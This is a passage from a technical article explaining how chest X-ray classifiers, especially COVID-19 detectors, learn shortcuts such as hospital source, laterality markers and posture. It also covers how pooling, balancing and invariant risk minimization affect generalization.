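|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Dataset II | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Since guessing scores 0.5, the models trained on Dataset I lost 47% of their advantage over guessing when tested on the other dataset, and those trained on Dataset II lost 60%. Drawing both groups from one region did not produce a model that generalized better.

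### Other explanations for the drop

DeGrave and colleagues tested whether the gap between internal and external scores arose because their network was flexible enough to fit quirks that a simpler model would have missed. They repeated the experiment with AlexNet, an older and simpler convolutional network, and with a logistic regression on features from a network trained only on everyday photographs. The gap did not narrow. They caution that the earlier evidence that bigger networks are more prone to shortcuts came from training with reweighted groups, whereas they had used ordinary training.

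The label might also have meant different things in the two datasets. Doctors tend to publish X-rays on which the disease is visible, while in the Spanish collection anyone with a positive laboratory test was labelled positive, including people with clear lungs. A model could therefore have learned real signs of COVID-19 from one dataset and still failed on the other. To check, the researchers relabelled the Spanish images so that a positive case also needed a radiologist's note of possible COVID-19. Models trained on the new labels scored 0.973 internally and 0.74 externally, compared with 0.995 and 0.70 before. The labels may explain a little of the gap, but most of it remained, and the external gain of 0.04 was smaller than the variation between training runs.

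### Evidence for particular shortcuts

To find the features the models were using, DeGrave and colleagues began with *saliency maps*, which mark the pixels that most influence a prediction. Their method gradually changes reference images into the X-ray being examined and records how strongly each pixel affects the model's output along the way. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted laterality markers (the letters that show left and right), arrows that appeared only in the online repository, the edges of the image, or the diaphragm.

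A saliency map shows where a model is sensitive, but not which feature there it responds to. The researchers therefore trained generative networks to turn a negative X-ray into one that resembled those in the positive collection, and the reverse. One network altered the image, a second scored how well the result passed for a real member of the other group, and a third reconstructed the original, which discouraged needless changes. The altered images had cloudier or clearer lungs, which is a medically relevant change, but they also had different laterality markers and different brightness at the borders. When the researchers gave these images to the COVID-19 detectors, the predictions usually flipped. The detectors must have been using something that the generative networks had changed, but this test can't show whether it was the lungs or something else, such as the markers.

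Editing one feature of an X-ray at a time can show how much a model relies on that feature. Researchers swapped the laterality markers between one infected patient's X-ray and one uninfected patient's. The model's probability of COVID-19 for the uninfected patient rose from about one in a million to about one in two. For the infected patient it fell only from 99.995% to 98.7%, so other features were still supporting that prediction. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the infected patient's score as much as the marker had, and only four raised the uninfected patient's score more.

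They ran a similar test on posture. Shoulders sat at the top of the frame in positive images and slightly lower in negative ones. Moving the shoulders in one uninfected patient's image up to the top corners raised the model's probability of COVID-19 from about 1 in 76,000 to 1 in 120, and again only four of 1,000 random patches had a larger effect. The model still classified the image as negative. These edits are good evidence that the models used markers and posture, but edits to individual images don't measure how much of the 0.992 depended on either.

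### Shortcuts that an external test can miss

*Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (2020), a review of COVID-19 detectors, found that 47 of 61 papers tested their models only on data from the source they had trained on. Another paper's supposedly external test set contained data used to train its model.

Even a proper external test would miss a shortcut that worked in both datasets, and DeGrave and colleagues suspected that some shortcuts did. They trained networks to predict a patient's sex, or whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front (AP) or the back, and these networks still had AUROCs of about 0.95 or higher on the other dataset.

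For such a feature to inflate the external score, its link with COVID-19 must also run in the same direction in both datasets. The preprint's supplement has the numbers for a rough check:

| | Dataset I, negative source | Dataset I, COVID-19 source | Dataset II, negative source | Dataset II, COVID-19 source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 43.5% | 35.8% | 50.9% | 43.2% |
| AP images | 40.0% | 26.0% | 4.7% | 58.1% |
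| Mean age | 46.9 | 57.0 | 65.5 | 61.2 |

Women are about eight percentage points scarcer in the COVID-19 source both times, so a model that used sex would gain a little on either dataset. It would be very little, because sex alone gives an AUROC of about 0.54. The links with AP images and with age reverse between the datasets. A model that had learned them from one would do worse on the other, and the external test would catch it. (The Dataset I figures are approximate, since its COVID-19 source includes the 96 other images.)

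Posture is a stronger candidate than sex for a shortcut common to both datasets, because DeGrave and colleagues found the same difference in positioning in both. They conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19, because about half of it disappeared on external data and shared shortcuts supported part of the rest. This conclusion is plausible, but they did not measure how much the shared shortcuts contributed.

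### Removing the cues from pooled images

Several groups have tried deleting the letters and arrows from X-rays or making similar changes. Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, covered the centre of each X-ray with a black square that hid most of the lungs, and trained a network to identify which of four collections the image came from. They also augmented the training images with random flips, small shifts and small rotations. The network could tell any two collections apart with an AUROC of at least 0.92. The lowest AUROC was still 0.92 after they evened out the contrast and trimmed the images to make their proportions less revealing, so these alterations had not removed the information that identified the source.

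Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen (2022), in *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, blacked out everything except the lungs. They used COVIDx, a pooled collection whose negative images all came from one source and whose positive images came from five others. Four networks found 77% to 87% of the COVID-19 cases in new COVIDx images before masking and 80% to 87% after. The masked models still did much worse on a Spanish collection than on COVIDx. Dhont and colleagues attribute the remaining bias to overall differences in pixel values, which remained after they tried to standardise the images. Masking also leaves the outline of the lungs visible, so posture may have contributed.

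The same researchers ran perhaps the most direct test of whether such models recognise the source or the disease. They trained networks on positive images from COVIDx and negative images from the Spanish collection, then tested them on positive images from the Spanish collection and negative images from COVIDx. The networks found 84% to 94% of COVID-19 cases in new images from the original mix, but only 4% to 8% in the swapped mix. When the researchers instead trained networks on the swapped mix and tested them on the original one, the networks found 42% to 80% of cases, but the reported precision implies that they also flagged more than nine in ten uninfected patients.

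Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, identified contrast and sharpness as two suspected cues among those remaining. Both depend on the X-ray machine and its software. Cropping can't remove them because they affect the same pixels that show the disease.

Zhang and colleagues took 46,894 normal X-rays from 2011 to 2016, split them at random, and altered the sharpness of one half. None of the patients had COVID-19, so a network trained to separate the halves could learn only about sharpness. They trained another network on contrast in the same way. They then tested both networks on X-rays from Henry Ford Health, a US hospital group, where the infected and uninfected patients came from the same hospitals and months. Each network had to score near 0.5 on the original images and near 1.0 after the researchers deliberately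 added the difference it was trained to detect. The first check matters because COVID-19 clouds the lungs and might itself have changed the contrast.

The sharpness network separated infected from uninfected patients on COVIDx with an AUROC of 0.84, and the contrast network reached 0.81, although neither had been trained on any COVID-19 images. On three datasets that medical professionals had assembled, their AUROCs ranged from 0.45 to 0.56.

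### More images, or both diagnoses from each hospital

Pedrosa and colleagues pooled 284,793 X-rays, far more than DeGrave and colleagues had. Of these, 5,751 came from COVID-19 patients, about 18 times as many positive images as in Dataset I. But all but 70 of the negative images came from three older collections that contained no COVID-19. The Pedrosa model scored about 0.99 on new images from the pool and between 0.55 and 0.84 on three other datasets. Its scores were lowest, 0.55 to 0.63, on the dataset from a Portuguese hospital that had contributed every patient it tested. That dataset is the closest of the three to ordinary practice.

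DeGrave and Janizek recommended a different kind of collection in an interview with Physics World, *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*: each institution should contribute both positive and negative cases. Zhang and colleagues' results support them. They trained one model on COVIDx and another on the Henry Ford images, which were similar in number (about 30,000 and 25,000), and tested both at other institutions:

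| Training data | Internal AUROC | External AUROC, three datasets |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.79 |

A developer who compared only the internal scores would have chosen the wrong model. The two datasets also differ in their patients and labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pooling. But Dhont and colleagues saw the same pattern when they took images of both diagnoses from the Spanish collection. Their networks scored lower internally, and their scores stayed roughly the same on COVIDx.

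The Henry Ford model, trained on well-matched patients, reached only 0.78, so much of the performance that DeGrave's models lost could probably never have come from the lungs. Pedrosa and colleagues found a similar limit at the Portuguese hospital, where even a model retrained on that hospital's own X-rays scored only 0.71 to 0.73.

The researchers improved their pooled model by changing its labels. Two radiologists reread a sample of the images without seeing the test results, and the researchers retrained the model on the radiologists' opinions. Its average AUROC at the Portuguese hospital rose from 0.59 to 0.66. The radiologists had judged about a third of the COVID-19 images in the pool to show no sign of the disease, so the COVID-19 sources now supplied negative examples too. That weakened the link between source and label, which may partly explain the improvement.

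Other failures of pooled models have more than one cause. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (Harkness, Hall and colleagues, 2021) retrained three published detectors on COVIDx to distinguish COVID-19, other pneumonia and no pneumonia. Accuracy was 86% to 88% on COVIDx and 22% to 45% on X-rays from hospitals in Leeds. But only 264 of the 4,305 "pneumonia" images that COVIDx had taken from one older collection were originally labelled pneumonia. Besides removing the shortcuts, the Leeds test was therefore a different and harder task.

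X-rays of patients with and without a disease can differ in ways unrelated to the disease even when they come from the same institution. In *Bias Analysis on Public X-Ray Image Datasets of Pneumonia and COVID-19 Patients*, Del Tejo Catalá, Salvador Igual and colleagues (2021) compared the grey levels of pneumonia and control images within three older collections that each contained both groups. In two of them, the area outside the lungs was enough to separate many of the pneumonia patients from the controls. They suggest that one reason may be that hospitals send their most suspicious cases to a different department with different equipment.

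## Adding a second hospital's chest X-rays

Most hospitals can supply X-rays of patients with and without a disease, so pooling their data doesn't have to link source to diagnosis as closely as the COVID-19 collections did. A weaker link remains whenever the disease is more common at one hospital than at the other. Zech and colleagues studied this case with chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, where 1.2% were labelled as showing pneumonia, and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% were. Many of the Mount Sinai patients were too ill to travel to the radiology department. The hospital's labelling software also counted an X-ray as positive even if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

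The researchers trained one network on each hospital's images and another on both. They also tested the networks in Indiana, at a hospital group that had supplied no training images. The AUROCs were:

| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

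Training on X-rays from both hospitals raised the pooled score to 0.931, well above that of either single-hospital network. The scores within each hospital changed little, from 0.802 to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and from 0.750 to 0.733 at the NIH.

The pooled score can be higher than the score at either hospital because AUROC compares every patient who has pneumonia with every patient who doesn't. In about three quarters of those pairs, the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH. A network that recognises the hospital can rank the patient with pneumonia higher in such a pair without using the lungs. To reach 0.931 overall, the joint network must have ranked nearly all of these pairs correctly.

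The joint network also had the highest score in Indiana, but the Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for that score (0.745 to 0.885) overlaps the intervals of both single-hospital networks.

Zech and colleagues then varied the prevalence themselves. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept pneumonia at 5% overall while changing how the cases were divided:

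| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC, both hospitals pooled | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Networks trained with a wider prevalence gap between the hospitals scored better on the hospitals' pooled images and worse on the Indiana images, though Indiana had too few cases for the exact order of its scores to mean much. Only the network trained on equal prevalences scored about the same on both sets.

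### Four collections and 108 comparisons

*When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured worst-group accuracy instead of pooled AUROC, because pooled AUROC can rise while the model gets worse for some patients. The study used four public collections of chest X-rays: MIMIC from Boston (243,000 images), CheXpert from Stanford (192,000), the NIH collection (113,000) and PadChest from Spain (100,000). The nine yes-or-no labels were seven findings, "any of these" and "no finding".

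For each comparison, the researchers trained one DenseNet-121, a common convolutional network, on chest X-rays from hospital A and a second copy on X-rays from both A and B. They then tested both models on new images from A and B, divided into four groups by hospital and diagnosis. They made 108 comparisons, one for each combination of twelve ordered hospital pairs and nine labels. Training already included standard data augmentation, with random flips, small rotations and random crops.

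This design favours adding data because the new images come from the hospital where the model is tested. Even so, worst-group accuracy fell in 47 of the 108 comparisons, or 43%. Some of the benefit in the other 61 came simply from having more images. When Compton and colleagues cut the two-hospital training sets to the size of the original one, worst-group accuracy fell in 51% of comparisons.

Adding 80,000 or more training images from the test hospital did not reliably improve scores, which is surprising, but the 43% figure is not evidence that a second hospital usually does harm. It counts falls of any size, and random variation between training runs would have lowered about half of the scores even if the new images had made no difference. The comparisons also overlap, since the same two-hospital model is used for adding B to A and for adding A to B.

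The likely reason is that the hospitals differ in how common each finding is:

| Finding | MIMIC | CheXpert | NIH | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 6.8% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 4.8% |
| Enlarged heart | 17.1% | 12.4% | 2.5% | 9.2% |
| Pleural effusion | 23.2% | 40.3% | 11.9% | 6.0% |
| Collapsed lung (pneumothorax) | 4.2% | 9.3% | 4.7% | 0.3% |

A model trained only on CheXpert can't improve its predictions by recognising that an image came from CheXpert, because every training image did. Once the developer adds PadChest, the odds of an effusion are more than ten times as high for a CheXpert image as for a PadChest one. The added data have created a spurious correlation that neither collection contained, like the one in the two-hospital calculation.

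Compton and colleagues tested whether the models used the hospital as a shortcut. A model that does so should become more accurate for patients whose diagnosis can be guessed correctly from the hospital alone, here CheXpert patients with an effusion and PadChest patients without one, and less accurate for the rest. Learning more about the disease itself would not be expected to reduce accuracy for any group. Of the 47 comparisons in which worst-group accuracy fell, 37 showed the pattern expected from a shortcut.

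The effect of adding a hospital depends on the finding being detected as well as its prevalence. It nearly always helped models detect an enlarged heart but seldom helped them detect pneumonia, although the prevalence of both varies a lot between hospitals. Compton and colleagues suggest that an enlarged heart is easier to see, so the model gains less from using the hospital as a cue. Differences in how the datasets define pneumonia could also be responsible.

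### Recognising the hospital

For any of this to happen, the network must be able to tell the hospitals apart, and it can do so from a very small part of an X-ray. Compton and colleagues shrank each X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels and trained networks on a square cut from the centre. With a square of 128 by 128 pixels, a network correctly identified which of four collections an X-ray came from 99.4% of the time. With 8 by 8 pixels, about a thousandth of the image, it was still right 73.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. From the same 8 by 8 square, a network could separate MIMIC and CheXpert from NIH and PadChest with 99.6% accuracy.

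File formats may partly explain that last split. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, used the same four collections. Their NIH and PadChest images were PNG files, which preserve every pixel, while the other two collections were JPEGs, which discard some detail. They converted everything to JPEG with the same compression setting and resized the images to match. They also cropped each image to the lungs and blacked out the top corners, where markers tend to be. A network still identified which collection an image came from with 99.3% accuracy.

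It reached 99.0% from images with everything except the heart, lungs and nearby vessels removed, and 88.6% from thin white outlines of the organs. The outlines have no contrast or compression, but they may reveal who the patients were or how they were positioned. The share of images taken from the front (AP) ranges from 17% in PadChest to 85% in CheXpert, according to *Enhancing domain generalization in the AI-based analysis of chest radiographs* (Tayebi Arasteh, Kuhl and colleagues, 2023).

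Networks trained only to diagnose disease also pick up this information. Compton and colleagues fitted a simple linear classifier to embeddings from 90 such models. It could tell any of the hospitals apart almost perfectly, including hospitals whose images the model had never seen in training. Disease predictions from the same embeddings were only 70% to 80% accurate. As a check, the researchers also tried to separate images from the same hospital, and the classifier did no better than guessing. The information was spread across the embedding, so a developer couldn't remove it by deleting a few numbers. These results are evidence that the models encode the hospital, while the evidence that they use it comes from the group accuracies.

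Training on X-rays from a single hospital doesn't entirely avoid the problem. In Zech and colleagues' study, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white inverted.

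### A shortcut or a shifted threshold

Some of the falls in worst-group accuracy have a simpler explanation. When a developer adds a hospital where the disease is rare, the share of diseased images in the training data drops, and the model becomes less likely to predict disease in general. It then misses more diseased patients at both hospitals, even if its predictions don't depend on where an image came from. The developer could fix this by lowering the threshold, the probability above which the model predicts disease.

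Compton and colleagues' accuracies make this a serious possibility. The median worst-group accuracy was 0.36 for an enlarged heart and 0.16 for pneumonia, while a coin toss would get 0.50 in every group. Models that bad in one group are probably answering "healthy" almost every time, as a classifier that picks the likelier answer will do when a disease is rare. The harm also tended to be greater when the added hospital had less disease than the original one. A shortcut should cause trouble whichever hospital has more disease, so this asymmetry fits the threshold explanation better. (It also fits a simpler one, that a hospital with more disease supplies more examples to learn from.)

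The four groups can separate the two explanations. Suppose hospital A has more disease than hospital B, and adding B to the training data makes the model either more reluctant in general or more reliant on the hospital:

| Group | Accuracy if the model is more reluctant everywhere | Accuracy if the model uses the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased, hospital A | falls | rises |
| Healthy, hospital A | rises | falls |
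| Diseased, hospital B | falls | falls |
| Healthy, hospital B | rises | rises |

We can tell the two explanations apart only at hospital A, because they predict the same changes at hospital B but opposite changes at A. If the model has learned a shortcut, it should detect more cases of disease at A but also raise more false alarms there.

The 37 comparisons with a shortcut pattern are evidence that the models used the shortcut, but they aren't conclusive. Compton and colleagues calculated one accuracy for diseased patients at hospital A combined with healthy patients at B, and another for healthy patients at A combined with diseased patients at B. In these 37 cases one accuracy rose and the other fell, whereas a general change in threshold would usually move both in the same direction. Separate accuracies for all four groups would be more convincing.

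Zech and colleagues' five training sets avoid this difficulty, since pneumonia made up 5% of each one and AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. An experiment in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) rules out a general threshold shift even more directly. In its training set, 90% of the pneumonia images came from MIMIC and 90% of the healthy ones from CheXpert, and the test set swapped the two sources. In each set, half the patients had pneumonia.

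An ordinary network was right 89% of the time on new images with the original mix and 37% of the time on images with the mix reversed. When half the patients are ill, a model that applies a single threshold to a score with any real bearing on pneumonia is right at least half the time, so this network must have been using the source of the X-rays. But the experiment was deliberately extreme. The correlation was much stronger than the natural one between these collections, and the researchers shrank the X-rays to 32 by 32 pixels, which must have hidden much of the pneumonia.

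*From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) tested a chest X-ray system on 5,992 cases from 13 Thai hospitals outside the one that developed it. The average AUROC was 0.970, barely below the 0.994 at the original hospital, but with the threshold unchanged, the system caught only 82% of positive cases. This is close to a pure threshold shift, so the system mostly needs a new threshold, whereas a model that has learned to tell hospitals apart instead of lungs needs different training.

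### Balancing the two hospitals

Compton and colleagues also tried balancing each pair of hospitals by discarding images, mostly healthy ones, from the hospital with less disease. In 45 of the 47 comparisons where adding the second hospital's images had done harm, balancing gave higher worst-group accuracy than leaving the data unbalanced.

Balancing helped less than this suggests, because only 33 of those 45 balanced models also beat the model trained on one hospital. For the other 12, leaving out the second hospital's data would still have been better. Balancing also made results worse in 26 of the 61 comparisons in which the extra data had helped.

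Taken over all 108 comparisons, the record is good. Without balancing, two hospitals did worse than one 47 times. With balancing, this happened about 21 times. The benefit depended on which hospital was added:

| Hospital added | Worst-group accuracy fell, unbalanced | Worst-group accuracy fell, balanced |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 59% | 22% |
| PadChest | 44% | 15% |
| CheXpert | 37% | 30% |
| MIMIC | 33% | 11% |

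The loss of images probably explains many of the cases where balancing hurt. To match NIH's pneumonia rate to MIMIC's, a developer would have to discard about four fifths of the NIH collection. When Compton and colleagues held the size of the training set constant, balancing did worse than not balancing in 16% of comparisons, down from about a quarter. They didn't try weighting the images, which would have kept all of them, but they note that earlier work found the two methods gave similar results.

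Balancing by this method breaks the link between hospital and disease, but it also discards healthy images, which raises the share of diseased ones and makes the model more likely to predict disease. Some of the 45 improvements may therefore be threshold effects. The researchers found that balancing helped most when disease prevalence differed widely between the hospitals, but either explanation fits this finding, because a wider gap means both a stronger correlation to break and more healthy images to discard.

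### When a balanced confounder still matters

Puli and colleagues show that even after balancing, the hospital can still matter once a model takes the rest of the image into account, because some image features depend on both the disease and the hospital.

Suppose a disease makes the lungs one unit brighter on an X-ray, and hospital B's scanner also makes them one unit brighter:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
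|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0 | 1 |
| Diseased | 1 | 2 |

In balanced data, each of the four groups has a quarter of the patients. A model that uses only brightness can correctly classify patients with a brightness of zero or two. At a brightness of one, the patient may be a sick person from A or a healthy person from B, so the model has to guess, and its overall accuracy is 75%.

Now let the balanced model meet new patients. If 90% of the diseased patients are at B and 90% of the healthy ones at A, almost everyone has a brightness of zero or two, and the model is right 95% of the time. If the diseased patients are mostly at A and the healthy ones mostly at B, almost everyone has a brightness of one, and its accuracy drops to 55%. The model learned from perfectly balanced data, and its performance still depends on how disease and hospital go together. With y for the diagnosis, z for the hospital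 and x for the image features the model has, balancing ensures the equality on the left but not the one that fails on the right:

$$P(y \mid z) = P(y), \qquad P(y \mid x, z) \neq P(y \mid x)$$

A model that could also identify the hospital would subtract one unit from each of B's images and be right every time, whatever the mix of patients. So when a scanner alters the same feature that shows the disease, preventing the model from identifying the scanner may make it less accurate.

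Compton and colleagues' results give this idea some support. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis, and the hospital was also hardest to identify from the atelectasis models' embeddings, with 93% accuracy compared with 99%. The connection is tentative because atelectasis is only one of nine labels and 93% is still high.

Puli and colleagues propose a stricter goal than balancing. They look for a summary of the image that predicts the diagnosis, such that also knowing the hospital would not improve the prediction in balanced data. In the brightness example, this summary would be the brightness corrected for the scanner. Their method first weights the images to break the link between confounder and label, then penalises the network if the confounder can still be predicted from the summary and the label together.

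The method didn't require a record of every confounder either. It used the outer border of each X-ray as a stand-in, since the border carries traces of the scanner but no sign of pneumonia. On the reversed MIMIC and CheXpert test, this raised accuracy from 37% to 61%. On the original mix, accuracy fell from 89% to 75%, as expected when a model stops using a shortcut that works there. But 61% is not much better than chance, and the border can't stand in for a confounder that leaves no trace in it.

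### Training on more than two hospitals

Compton and colleagues tested only yes-or-no tasks, pairs of hospitals and one network architecture, and they say that results might differ beyond those limits. The architecture is a real concern because performance at another hospital can vary widely between architectures. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* trained seven architectures on each of the same four collections. For those trained on CheXpert, AUROCs ranged from 0.74 to 0.85 on new CheXpert images and from 0.54 to 0.88 on PadChest. Some of that spread may be due to chance, since each architecture had one training run, and *From pre-training to downstream performance* (2026) found that repeated runs differ more on outside collections than on the original one.

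Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues provide the largest test with more hospitals, using 610,000 chest X-rays from the same four collections and a Vietnamese one, VinDr-CXR. They trained networks on four collections and tested them on the one left out. To separate variety from quantity, they compared 15,000 images from each of four collections with 60,000 from a single collection. For their convolutional network, the average AUROCs across seven labels were:

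| Tested on | Lowest, one collection | Highest, one collection | Four collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR | 0.846 | 0.869 | 0.870 |
| NIH | 0.707 | 0.740 | 0.739 |
| CheXpert | 0.730 | 0.765 | 0.745 |
| MIMIC | 0.745 | 0.769 | 0.766 |
| PadChest | 0.804 | 0.824 | 0.828 |

(The table leaves out networks trained only on VinDr-CXR, which had 15,000 images to learn from and usually did worse.)

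At equal size, the mixture came close to the best single collection in four of the five tests but fell short on CheXpert. The mixture is still useful because a developer doesn't know in advance which single collection will suit a new hospital. When the researchers used all the images, the four-collection networks beat every single-collection network in all five tests, so variety and quantity together helped at hospitals outside the training data.

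At hospitals in the training data, performance improved mainly on the small collections. The convolutional network's AUROC on VinDr-CXR rose from 0.887 to 0.944 when it trained on all five collections, but hardly changed on CheXpert and MIMIC. *Leveraging Large-Scale Public Data for Artificial Intelligence-Driven Chest X-Ray Analysis and Diagnosis*, from January 2026, reports that gains levelled off similarly when only the size of the training set increased. On external X-rays, the AUROC for pneumonia rose from 0.841 with about 8,000 training images to 0.891 with 40,000, while the AUROC for tuberculosis stayed at 0.994.

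These results are compatible with Compton and colleagues' findings because the two studies measured different things. AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients. If a model raises every patient's score by the same amount because of the hospital they come from, the ranking within that hospital doesn't change. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues' AUROC results show that networks learned to recognize the diseases better when trained on data from more hospitals, but not whether those networks miss more patients at one hospital and raise more false alarms at another.

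A model is less able to use this shortcut when its task is to trace a structure or lesion in a scan, since knowing the hospital doesn't reveal where to draw the outline. *Deep learning-Based Diffusion MRI Tractography* (2025), on tracing nerve pathways in the brain, compared training on 20 people from six sites with training on 20 from one. The six-site model overlapped slightly better with the reference tracings (64.5% against 62.7%), and it did better even at the site that supplied all of the other model's training data. *Automatic segmentation of spinal cord lesions in MS* likewise reports no loss of performance after adding a second site.

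Even tracing can be less accurate at a new site. *Deep EM with Hierarchical Latent Label Modelling for Multi-Site Prostate Lesion Segmentation* (2026) trained a model on prostate scans from three sites. At one site, the model's overlap with the doctors' outlines was 39.7% when the training data included scans from that site and 28.1% when it did not. This may be partly because doctors at different sites draw the outlines differently.

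The choice of hospital can matter as much as the number of hospitals added. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) predicted deaths in intensive care from patient records rather than images. For one hospital that had no more data of its own, they tried adding data from each of 11 others and found that none was sure to help. They recommend measuring how much a candidate hospital's data differ from the target hospital's before adding them.

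*A Heterogeneous Ensemble for Multi-Center COVID-19 Classification from Chest CT Scans* (2026) repeats images from the smaller centres until every centre contributes equally to each training step. This keeps the largest centre from dominating, but it doesn't balance the diagnoses within each centre. It would not remove the shortcut in the two-hospital calculation, because both hospitals there were already the same size.

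*Robust Multi-Source Covid-19 Detection in CT Images* (2026) trains its network to predict each scan's source as well as the diagnosis, with a correction for centres that supply few scans. By Puli and colleagues' reasoning, this could help the network account for each scanner's effect on the image. It could equally make it easier for the network to use the source as a shortcut to the diagnosis, if the proportion of patients with COVID-19 differs between centres.

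## How many hospitals would be enough

Ordinary training pools the images from all hospitals, which hides how each feature's link with the diagnosis varies between them. Suppose a chest drain correctly indicates a collapsed lung 90% of the time at one hospital and 80% at another, while the visible edge of the lung is equally reliable at both. A developer who keeps the two sets of images separate can detect that one feature's link is unstable, even if nobody has recorded which patients had drains. *Invariant learning* uses such differences to keep only features whose relation to the diagnosis is the same at every hospital in the training data, in the hope that it will also hold at new hospitals. The developer has to know which hospital each image came from, but doesn't need a list of confounders.

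Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, turned the idea into a training objective, usually called IRM. They split the model into a part Φ that turns an image into features and a classifier w that turns the features into a diagnosis. With R^e for the average loss at hospital e, the objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every training hospital } e$$

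Minimizing the sum on the left is ordinary training. The condition on the right requires a single classifier, w, to be the best one for the features Φ produces at each hospital individually. If Φ kept the drain, the best classifier for the first hospital would give it more weight than the best classifier for the second, so no single w would be best at both.

The objective is hard to solve because each condition contains its own optimisation problem, so Arjovsky and colleagues use a penalty in practice. The penalty measures how steeply each hospital's loss would change if someone scaled all the model's scores up or down. It is zero when no small change of scale would reduce any hospital's loss.

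They tested this version on handwritten digits, where the task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit's shape matched the label 75% of the time. They also coloured the digits so that colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. Ordinary training gave 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. IRM gave 70.8% and 66.9%.

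Two environments were enough here, but the test result overstates IRM's performance. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) points out that the original experiment chose IRM's settings partly by accuracy in the test environment, which a developer can't do for a hospital that has supplied no data. When Kamath and colleagues chose the settings using only the training environments, the model had a higher test loss than one that always gives a neutral answer.

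### One equation for each hospital

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many environments IRM needs in a simple model of the data. The diagnosis y is 1 with probability η and −1 otherwise. It gives rise to true signs z_c and spurious features z_s, which together produce the image x:

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_s \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I), \qquad x = f(z_c, z_s)$$

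Each feature follows a bell curve, centred on one value for diseased patients and on the negative of that value for healthy ones. Only the spurious means μ_e and the spurious noise σ_e differ between hospitals. The prevalence η, the appearance of the disease and the function f are the same everywhere, and f loses no information. The developer has unlimited images from each hospital.

Let E be the number of hospitals and d the number of spurious dimensions, meaning the number of entries in z_s. For linear f and Φ, Rosenfeld and colleagues proved two things:

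- If E ≤ d and the hospitals' spurious means are linearly independent, some Φ uses spurious features, satisfies the IRM condition exactly, and has strictly lower risk than the best predictor built on true signs alone. IRM picks the lowest loss among the models that satisfy its condition, so its best solution relies on spurious features.
- If E > d, every Φ that satisfies the condition ignores the spurious features, unless its classifier is zero. This requires the means to be in general position (roughly, no hospital's mean is a weighted combination of the others' with weights that sum to one) and a further technical condition on the noise levels.

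The reason is a count of equations and unknowns. To separate two bell curves with opposite means, the best classifier weights a feature by twice its mean divided by its variance. A mixture of spurious features, with weights p of total length one, therefore gets the same weight at every hospital if

$$p^\top \mu_e = c\,\sigma_e^2 \quad \text{for every hospital } e$$

for some constant c. That is one equation per hospital, with d unknown weights to satisfy them. With no more hospitals than weights, and independent means, a solution always exists.

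An example with two spurious features illustrates such a solution. The table gives each feature's mean in diseased patients, and the noise has a variance of 1 everywhere.

| Hospital | Image brightness | Drain shadow | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| C | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |

If a developer trains on A and B, the IRM condition rules out brightness alone and the drain alone, because each is more informative at one hospital than at the other. But their sum behaves identically at both hospitals, so it satisfies the condition, and it is right 92% of the time. If the true sign is right 75% of the time, as in the two-hospital calculation, a model that uses both the sign and the sum is 94% accurate at A and B, but 16% accurate at a new hospital where both spurious links are reversed. If the developer adds C, the sum no longer satisfies the condition,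 and neither does any other mixture of the two features.

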